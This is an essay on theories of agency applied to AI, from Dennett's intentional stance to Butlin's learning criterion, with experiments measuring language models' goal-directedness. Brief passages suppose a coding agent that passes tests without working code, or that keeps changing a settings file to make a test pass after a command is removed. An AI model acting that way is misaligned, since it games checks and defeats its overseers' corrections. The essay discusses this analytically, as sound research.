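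Floridi reverses this verdict with his phrase "agency without intelligence". He treats everything that exists, including people, as information, and calls anything an agent if it can act on its informational surroundings and be affected by them. On this view, software has an advantage over people because it is made of the same stuff as the digital environment it works in. In 2007, Floridi predicted that people would hand over memories, decisions and routine tasks to artificial agents.

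Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to describe language models as collective intelligence without agency. They attribute the intelligence to the many people who wrote and curated the training texts, and worry that calling the program an agent hides human responsibility. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* rejects Floridi's claim that the models lack intelligence, but also questions whether they are agents. It calls a system an agent only if some things are "up to" the system. A thermostat switches the heating on without anyone's help, but whether the heating comes on is not up to the thermostat in this sense.

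### A robot at its dock and a patient on a ventilator

A robot vacuum cleaner comes close to meeting the asymmetry condition, because it drives itself back to its dock when its battery runs low and can then carry on working. It fails the other two conditions. It can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and then work again, while a bacterium that runs out of energy in warm water begins to break down. The manufacturer also chose the battery level at which the robot turns back. A robot that found its own power, replaced its own worn parts and broke down for good if it did these things badly would be much more like the bacterium.

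A patient on a ventilator raises the opposite problem. She cannot stay alive without machines and staff, yet if she is awake and writes a note asking for the window to be opened, she is plainly acting. The account can still count her as an agent, because her cells turn food and oxygen into living tissue and her own habits and concerns guide what she writes. The ventilator only supplies air that her body then uses. But if a patient can depend on others for survival and still be an agent, then a language model's dependence on engineers does not by itself show that the model is not one. Barandiaran and Almendros have to rely on the stronger claim that a model contributes nothing to its own upkeep. A language agent that earned money and paid for its own servers would make that claim harder to defend.

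Functionalists object more broadly that the account makes something very like life a requirement for agency without showing why. They hold that mental capacities depend on what a system's states do, not on what the system is made of. Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a definition of agency should allow for agents with different origins and materials. Otherwise we would have to deny agency to an AI system whose behaviour and internal functions exactly matched a person's. Research might show that only living things can be agents, but Dung thinks the definition should not assume this.

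Defenders can answer that their requirement concerns organisation, not biology, so a self-producing system made of silicon would qualify. They can also say that they explain why a standard belongs to the system itself and not to an observer, which the functionalist takes for granted. This is a good explanation for the bacterium, but it doesn't show that self-maintenance is the only source of standards. Once habits also count, it is difficult to exclude software on principle. Suppose a language agent's saved notes lead it to work in a certain way, and working that way leads it to write similar notes for the next session. The pattern sustains itself to some extent, though it runs on a company's servers. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that genuine digital agency may still be possible, and David Abel and co-authors argue that whether a system meets such conditions depends on the observer's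 frame of reference.

### Learning what leads to what

Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds another source of standards in a system's history of learning. Butlin looks for the most basic difference between agents and everything else, and leaves out human refinements such as emotions and reflection on one's motives. An agent's activity can succeed or fail, unlike a glacier's. But a heart can also pump well or badly, and it is not an agent, so agency requires something more.

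Butlin starts from the American philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour governed by thought. A bird that learns to eat red pellets illustrates the three requirements of Dretske's theory. First, some state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets being in front of it. Second, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. Third, it learns this partly because of the correlation, since pecking at those moments brings food. The state then makes the bird peck because of what it indicates, which for Dretske amounts to the bird's thinking that there is a red pellet.

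The learning requirement excludes some unlikely agents. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating, and the scarlet gilia, a wild flower, has one that tracks the season and changes the colour of its petals. Neither learned the connection between the state and its effect, which came from an engineer in the thermostat and from evolution in the flower. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning. Butlin replies that a system that learns depends less on what its designers knew, but grants that a full justification would need more.

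His own criticism is that Dretske requires too little. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, was trained by supervised learning. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust its weights. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's requirements, although it pursues no goal.

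According to Butlin, AlexNet has no way to learn that one output can help a later one succeed. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. By contrast, DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games, made moves that changed what appeared on the screen. It received the screen's pixels and the score, but not the correct move. To do well, it had to learn that a move that earns nothing now may make it possible to score points later.

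DQN does this by estimating, for each move in each situation, how much reward will follow in total. After a move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the old estimate for making move *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward the program just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation. The discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count for a little less.

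In a simple game, the program can take either a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the program makes each correction in full. The first time it opens the chest, the correction is 10 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for opening the chest becomes 10. The next time it takes the key, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for taking the key becomes 9 because the key leads to the chest, even though it earns no points itself. The estimate for the coin never rises above 1, so the program comes to choose the key.

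Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it his criterion for agency. An agent must produce some outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to bring about a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions. A robot that an engineer has programmed to move efficiently through a maze is not an agent, because it has not learned its route. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next.

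The most disputable consequence of Butlin's view is that a program can behave exactly like an agent without being one. Suppose researchers record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second program to do the same. Both programs take the key, but Butlin counts only DQN as an agent, because it learned to take the key from the results of doing so, while the copy learned by imitating DQN. He compares this to biological function, which on a mainstream view also depends on history: hearts are for pumping because pumping made hearts persist. A functionalist will find it odd that two programs with the same dispositions could differ in agency. Butlin has a good case that they differ in why they behave as they do, but this difference does not matter for predicting their next move.

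### From predicting text to long tasks

Pre-training resembles supervised learning, because the model's predictions don't affect the text it has to predict. When people later use the model, its outputs become inputs, but pre-training gave it no chance to learn how to exploit this. Butlin therefore concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents. They are in much the same position as the copy of DQN, because they learned to reproduce words that people had often chosen for their effects.

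A later paper by Butlin, "The agency in language agents", addresses systems with more parts. Its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, explains the worry that language agents may not be agents at all, because they select their outputs by querying a language model. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin considers four kinds of system:

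- **A chatbot without fine-tuning** is a borderline case. The verdict depends on whether what the model picks up from its current input counts as systematic learning.
- **A chatbot trained by reinforcement on human ratings** is an agent, with the reservation that developers train it on single prompts and not on whole conversations.
- **Generative agents** are agents. These are 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a small virtual town, with stored memories, lists of goals and periodic reflection on what has happened. One of them, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited other characters and coordinated the event.
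- **Reflexion**, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results, is the clearest case, because its builders designed it to extract information about what helps to reach a goal.

The example of the coin and the key also illustrates the reservation about chatbots. If developers score each answer separately, a model can learn that an early sentence makes a better ending possible, but it has much less opportunity to learn that asking the user a question, which is useless as an answer, may lead to a better answer two turns later.

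Reinforcement learning on long tasks removes this limit. Suppose a model that has learned from text then trains on programming tasks of several hundred steps, with a reward at the end if the program works. Running a test early brings no immediate reward, but it can produce an error message that leads to the right repair. Over many tasks, training makes such steps more likely where they tend to lead to success. Developers often reward whole attempts instead of passing credit back move by move as DQN does, but Butlin's criterion also covers Monte Carlo control, a simpler method that averages the total reward that followed each move and keeps no record of where the move led. A model with this second stage of training is therefore an agent by his criterion.

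A model that learns from the results of its own actions may still produce output that isn't action. Butlin thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of what it does. The model's grammar comes mainly from the texts it was trained on. Its habit of running tests could come from those texts, since programmers write about running tests, or from reinforcement. If the base model rarely ran tests and the finished model does so regularly, reinforcement is the likely explanation. If both run tests regularly, the habit may have survived because it was rewarded or because nothing in the training discouraged it. Researchers could train a copy of the model on tasks where tests are slow and useless, and check whether the habit fades.

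The learning account also ties a system's goal to the feedback that shaped it, which may not match what the user wants. For example, a user may ask for a program that works, while training rewarded programs that pass tests, and a program can pass its tests without working properly. A system can also have goals in Butlin's sense without having desires. According to the slides, he illustrates this with Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees but sees no value in doing so. For Butlin, a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a creature's desires fit together. The characters in the virtual town fail the second requirement because their designers fixed their goals. A language agent could therefore count as an agent through learning and still lack the desires that Davidson's theory requires.

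### Whether the learning must continue

Butlin rejects the objection that a released model, whose weights stay fixed, was an agent only during training. He prefers to start from actions and define them by their causes, rather than define agents by their capacity to learn in the right way. A model with fixed weights still produces outputs because of what it learned earlier. Similarly, a pianist whom an illness has left unable to learn anything new is still acting when she plays a sonata she learned as a student.

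Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a higher threshold for agency. In their model, an agent's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and external environment always influence its actions and goals, which in turn change all three. They conclude that language models are not agents yet, but suggest combining the design of Park's virtual characters with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

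Read strictly, this threshold would exclude the pianist, because her actions no longer change what she can do. It is more convincing as an account of what an agent needs to stay competent when its circumstances change. Chai and Railton make this more limited point when they say that models with fixed behaviour are no longer sufficient for new tasks in new environments, and that some newer methods let a system adapt while it works. Continued learning makes an agent more flexible, but the pianist is a good reason to doubt that agency requires it.

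### Profiles instead of a verdict

If a system can meet some conditions for agency and not others, describing its profile may be more informative than answering yes or no. Dung proposes five dimensions. Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek certain states and maintain them despite disturbances. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted and, at a higher level, to rely on learning rather than built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another's help. Planning is, at a minimum, learned sensitivity to instrumental value, a criterion Dung adopts from Butlin. Intentionality is acting for reasons.

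On this last dimension, acting for reasons, Dung is more demanding than Butlin. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung counts this only as an advanced form of goal-directedness. He points out that the brain also controls movement using representations that a person can neither experience nor reflect on, and we would not usually call these her reasons. He proposes that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

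In a 2025 working paper, last revised in July 2026, Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Together, these let a system represent its situation and its options, expect some options to serve its goals better than others, choose one, and revise its expectations when the result differs from them. Their examples at the lower end are a sponge larva and a "smart" vacuum cleaner. The larva swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef with at most a precursor of a nervous system. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering about, periodically checks for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly.

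Combining the two lists gives the following profiles for that vacuum cleaner and for a chat model without tools or stored notes:

| Capacity | Listed by | Chat model | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Both | Moderate within a conversation, but sensitive to wording | Low but steady: a clean floor |
| Autonomy | Both | Very low: waits for a prompt | Moderate: starts by itself and learns the room |
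| Planning | Both | Moderate: can write and follow several steps | Low: mostly a built-in routine |
| Efficacy | Dung | None: a person must act on the text | High within one home |
| Acting for reasons | Dung | Disputed: it can state and revise reasons | None |
| Representation | Chai and Railton | Very broad | Narrow: map and dust |
| Expectation and decision-making | Chai and Railton | Uncertain | Minimal |
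| Learning in use | Chai and Railton | Only within the conversation | Only its map |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The chat model scores higher on planning and the vacuum cleaner on efficacy, so the two can't be ranked overall. The profiles also show that connecting the chat model to other software would sharply raise its efficacy but might not change its representations or its disputed ability to act for reasons.

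A low score on one dimension also need not imply low scores on the others. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully aware but can move only her eyes, lacks efficacy. She scores highly on every other dimension. A chat model without tools also has low efficacy, but this is no evidence that it resembles her in any other way.

Profiles still need some threshold. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness, such as a robot that moves at random, has no agency, however much it does by itself. For the minimal level of goal-directedness, he adopts Dennett's interpretationist standard. A chess program meets it because we can often anticipate its moves by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen, but a pocket calculator does not, because supposing that it wants to get the sum right doesn't help us predict its answers any better than knowing that it calculates.

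## Agency as a description that predicts behaviour

The idea that a chess program has a goal and a pocket calculator has none comes from Daniel Dennett, who made it part of a general theory of belief and desire in "Intentional Systems" (1971) and later in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett started from how people predict what things will do, whereas in other accounts, a system is an agent because of something about it, such as a cause inside it, a need, or a history of learning. He distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour, which he called stances.

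Suppose a spectator wants to predict a chess computer's next move. She could take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics to the exact state of its circuits, which is possible in principle but unworkable in practice. She could take the design stance and rely on what the machine was built to do, just as people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This works only while the machine functions properly, so she would have to return to physics to predict the effects of spilt coffee. For a good program, the only practical method is the intentional stance, in which she treats the machine as a player that knows the position and wants to win, works out the best move, and expects the machine to make it.

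Dennett held that a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, and that there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and goals. He wrote that some computers "undeniably are" intentional systems, whether or not they can be conscious (quoted in Stephen Stich, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011).

### The trouble with thermostats

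Almost anything seems to qualify as an agent by this standard. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes a thermostat in Dennett's terms: it wanted the room at 65 degrees, noticed at noon that the room was colder, and closed the switch because it believed this would warm the room. This description fits what the thermostat does. Dennett himself imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. That description fits too, since the lectern stays where it is.

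McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They model a system as something that receives inputs and produces outputs, and ask whether its behaviour would be the best way to bring about some event, given what an observer takes the system to believe about its surroundings. They show that every system can be interpreted this way, though the interpretation may be trivial. For instance, if the event will happen whatever the system does, every behaviour is equally good at bringing it about. So we learn nothing about a language model from the mere fact that it can be described as pursuing a goal.

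Dennett's answer to this problem, in *Real Patterns* (1991), is that a description must save work. Suppose a picture of 900 dots shows broad black and white stripes, with a few dots changed at random. Writing "stripes" and listing the exceptions is shorter than recording the colour of every dot. For Dennett, the stripes are then a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed them. If someone had chosen each dot's colour by tossing a coin, there would almost certainly be no description shorter than the full list, and so no pattern.

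On this view, beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour that let us predict a great deal from very little information, though with some errors. Robert Nozick objected that beings with enough computing power could predict people's behaviour by physics alone and would not need to attribute beliefs to them. Dennett replied that such beings would miss something real. They could calculate how a stockbroker's fingers or vocal cords would move for each of the countless ways of placing an order for shares, without noticing that all of these movements placed the same order.

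This reply deals with the lectern, because anyone who knows that it is heavy can already predict that it will stay where it is. The thermostat is harder, since "it wants the room at 65 degrees" and "it closes the switch below 65 degrees" are about equally short and predict the same things. Bennett suggests asking whether attributing a goal groups together behaviour that a description of the mechanism leaves separate. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells, and a physiological description is unlikely to reveal what they have in common, whereas the goal of getting food does. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so a description of that mechanism already covers every case.

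For a language model, the main alternative to a description in terms of goals is the design stance, which predicts that the model will answer as its developers trained it to. That prediction is short and often right, whereas nobody can predict a chatbot's reply from billions of weights. A description in terms of goals has to predict behaviour better than the design stance does, for example by predicting which of several unusual methods a language agent will try after the usual one has failed.

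### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation, but leaves out the design stance. It considers two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. The system may be a "device", which follows a rule connecting inputs to outputs, or an "agent", which does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional errors. Each kind of explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the kind under which the observed behaviour was more likely.

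On this approach, a stone is a device. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the curve directly. A thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call the "knife edge" between device and agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

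One test of the calculation used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device could register only what was directly in front of it and which way it had last moved, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because this balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. When it moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92%, though both explanations predicted its movement badly.

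The result for one of their paths is more troubling because it depends on which explanations the calculation includes. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was almost certainly an agent if the calculation allowed agents to change their goals; otherwise, the device was the better explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

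### A wall in the way

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how such evidence builds up. A system on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and it moves right ten times. One hypothesis is that it follows the rule "always move right". The other is that it has the goal "reach the eastern square", which lies further along the same row. Each hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to the move it favours and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. Both favour moving right every time, so both give the ten moves a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The moves therefore provide no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, and neither would a thousand more like them on a longer row.

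Now someone puts a wall across the row, and the shortest way round it is over the top. The system moves up, goes right until it has passed the wall, and moves down again. The moves to the right still fit both hypotheses. Only the goal hypothesis favours the other two, and for each of them the comparison is

0.9 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 3) = 27

Each of these moves favours the goal by 27 to 1, and together by 27 × 27, or 729 to 1. An observer who began by thinking the rule 99 times as likely as the goal would now think the goal about 7 times as likely as the rule. The observer can learn more about which is correct from two moves after a change in the situation than from any number of moves before it.

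A defender of the rule can extend it to "move right, but go over the top of any wall and then return to the row", which explains the two moves just as well. We can then build a wall that is easier to pass from below, or move the eastern square to another row. If the system still reaches the square, the defender has to keep extending the rule, while the description of the goal gets no longer. If the system had kept pushing against the first wall, each push would have favoured the rule by 27 to 1.

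### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this kind of change to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They object that Orseau's method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it can count lucky accidents as agency. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is the best possible rock for stopping the water, but it would not change to fit a wider pipe.

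The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants the cheese should start to choose left. If they leave the cheese usually on the right but change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way, it should also choose left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right.

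A further experiment can show what the mouse wants by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets any cheese. A mouse that cared only about cheese would then stop responding to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

The mouse must have a chance to notice the change, for example over repeated trials. Otherwise the test would exclude people too. If an electrician swaps two light switches overnight, the homeowner will press the wrong one in the morning, but that doesn't show she had no purpose.

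A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the program it produces, because that program no longer changes. On Butlin's learning account, the finished program is an agent, because what it learned still explains what it does.

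The test applies less clearly to a released language model. Suppose a language agent has been deleting old files, and then reads a notice that the delete command now only moves them to an archive. If it switches to another command to delete them, its behaviour has adapted to a change in what its actions do, although its weights have not changed. The agent passes the test if its "policy" is the way it acts in this conversation, but fails if its policy is the fixed function from every possible input to an output.

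The test can also reveal influence that nobody intended. Some researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past users' behaviour. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system may therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

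### How well a goal predicts

A yes-or-no test doesn't show how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. An agent can have a goal and pursue it badly, so the method covers every level of success, from the worst to the best. For each level, the method uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which assumes nothing beyond the goal and the degree of skill. The score comes from whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does.

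In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best version also gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese, while guessing gives 0.5. The score is the average difference between the natural logarithms of the two predictions:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system with respect to something it cannot affect.

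The score measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, which may differ from how strongly a system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues scored perfect players in a grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind. When they made the target larger, the scores for reaching it fell, although the players were still perfect, because more ways of behaving would have reached it anyway. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a related measure, which compares the probability of a way of behaving when it is chosen to serve some goal with its probability when it is chosen at random.

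The result also depends heavily on what the investigator chooses to measure. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little insight in scoring a language model on the text it produces. It makes more sense to score it on something the text affects, such as whether a program works. But an investigator who leaves out the outcome a system pursues may get a misleadingly low score. The score can also change with the situation. For example, an investigator who sees ten moves along an empty row learns little about what happens at a wall.

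### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) examine choices of this kind in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They divide Barandiaran's conditions for agency into four and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a prior choice. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

- **A boundary.** When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the agent or as part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we can include the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
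- **Being the source of the action.** A wrecking ball knocks over a wall, and it seems wrong to say that the wall acted. But as Kenton and colleagues themselves note, their method can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees may "want" 20 degrees, and a rock may "want" to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals, we need some principle about which goals are meaningful.
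- **Adapting to circumstances.** A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts, and does not if only a change in the underlying rule counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they repeatedly call the choices involved "arbitrary". Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

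There is a good case that agency is relative to a frame, but this does not make it arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Predicting when she will arrive requires her speed relative to the track, and that speed has a correct value. The question for agency is whether a purpose can rule out frames in the same way.

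Suppose a company's language agent keeps overwriting a settings file, and an engineer wants to know whether removing one command will stop it. She has reason to count the model and its scaffold as the system, because together they will produce its next actions. Removing the command should be enough if the system is following a narrow rule, but if it is trying to make a test pass and the settings are in the way, it may find another way to change the file. She can check by removing the command in a test copy. A developer who is deciding whether to retrain the model has reason to include the training process as well, because that process would adapt to a new reward even if the finished model would not. The engineer and the developer may answer "Is it an agent?" differently while agreeing about everything the system will do.

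The silly examples are not a problem given the engineer's purpose. Saying that the broken thermostat "wants 20 degrees" doesn't help predict anything more than saying that it is stuck at 20 degrees. Saying that the rock wants to be recognised as a rock doesn't help predict where it will roll. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, mention predictive or explanatory usefulness as one possible principle for choosing a frame, so the disagreement is partly about the meaning of "arbitrary".

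Whether we attribute a goal to a system still depends partly on the observer. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a language with a single word for "goes round walls and returns to its row" would make the extended rule look simpler. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations of the same behaviour might work equally well, with no deeper fact to settle which was right. In borderline cases, such as the thermostat, a small change in how we describe the system can change whether we attribute a goal to it. If a system reaches its target past one new obstacle after another, we would need a much stranger description to avoid attributing a goal.

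### Agency as something people ascribe

Sociologists and anthropologists have defined agency in terms of the observer in another way. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is a status that people give one another, and sometimes machines, when they interact, rather than a property of an individual. They therefore consider it nonsensical to say that AI systems have "increasing agency". People may be treating these systems as agents more often, and researchers can study when and why this happens. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not.

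Timaite and Castelle borrow from linguistic anthropology the idea that agency has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, shape it towards an end, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and what they think one has a right or a duty to do. Timaite and Castelle examined six influential definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability.

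They also ask who benefits from calling a program an agent. If people accept that the program acted, a company may find it easier to blame an opaque neural network instead of the staff who built and released it. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company calls its own product an agent, but it is not evidence about how the product behaves. The system on the grid will go round the wall whatever anyone calls it, and people who refuse to attribute a goal to it will predict its moves less well.

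The claim that agency is only a social status is therefore too strong for Dennett's sense of agency. It is more convincing for accountability, which experiments with walls or icy floors cannot measure. Timaite and Castelle mention a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed and built. Passengers may find it natural to say that the car is trying to get them to the station and will take another street if the usual one is closed. If the car hits a cyclist, the success of that prediction does not determine whether the person at the wheel or the manufacturer should be held accountable.

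## Experiments on whether language models pursue goals

When a language model does a task badly, it may lack the ability or be only weakly directed at the goal. The measure of goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues proposed can give the same score in both cases. For example, a mouse that reaches the cheese only 60% of the time scores about 0.02 out of a possible 0.69, whether it has a poor sense of smell or little interest in cheese. One way to resolve the ambiguity is to measure the model's ability separately.

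### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. They compare the model's actual performance on a task with the performance of random choices and with the performance they would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. The score is

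(actual − random) ÷ (full use of ability − random)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) = 0.5. A more able model that could reach 20 cm but only reaches 17 cm builds a taller tower but scores 0.4. A less able model that uses its full abilities scores 1. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated what the model could do.

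The experiments simulated a table in text, with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model typed commands to measure a block, pick it up or stack it on another, and a program returned the result. Each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, but the model could measure a block any number of times. Averaging four measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.4 cm.

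In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, so it first had to find out which blocks were tallest. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires reasoning but no measuring. In a harder version, it had to both describe and build the two towers. The last task combined all these steps, and the heights were again unknown.

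Everitt and colleagues also tested each step separately to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. For example, they asked a model only to report the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which blocks a model with errors of that size would choose for its tower.

Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even these two seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the difference was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but went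 ahead and built poor towers.

Models often do worse as a transcript gets longer, which might explain the shortfall without any lack of effort. To test this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves, so length was not the main cause, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated ability.

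The method assumes that a model makes fuller use of its abilities on a short, separate step than on a long task. If a model measured carelessly in both, it would seem less able than it is, so its score would be too high. Poor planning could also look like lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, but on the tasks with two towers, they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may then be balancing the task against brevity.

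The study left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight models it tested, and the leading ones now reason at length. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, though researchers could still use the method to test them.

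### Rotated grids and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a text map of a grid showing its position, a goal square and any walls, and moved one square at a time. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. The model made 97.3% of its moves correctly on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Walls also made the task harder. The model made no mistakes on open grids, but only two thirds of its moves in mazes were correct.

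Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the starting square and the goal. These changes keep the difficulty the same but require different moves, so a model that had only learned to go down and right would do worse. They found no statistically significant difference in performance. The goal of reaching the marked square therefore explains the model's behaviour better than any fixed rule about directions.

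In the next experiment, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach the goal. It succeeded in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its incorrect moves took it closer to the key.

Arghal and colleagues also built a grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on an identical grid without a key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training texts to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress this association. Picking up the key could also have been a precaution, though the map showed that there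 was no door.

### What looking inside adds

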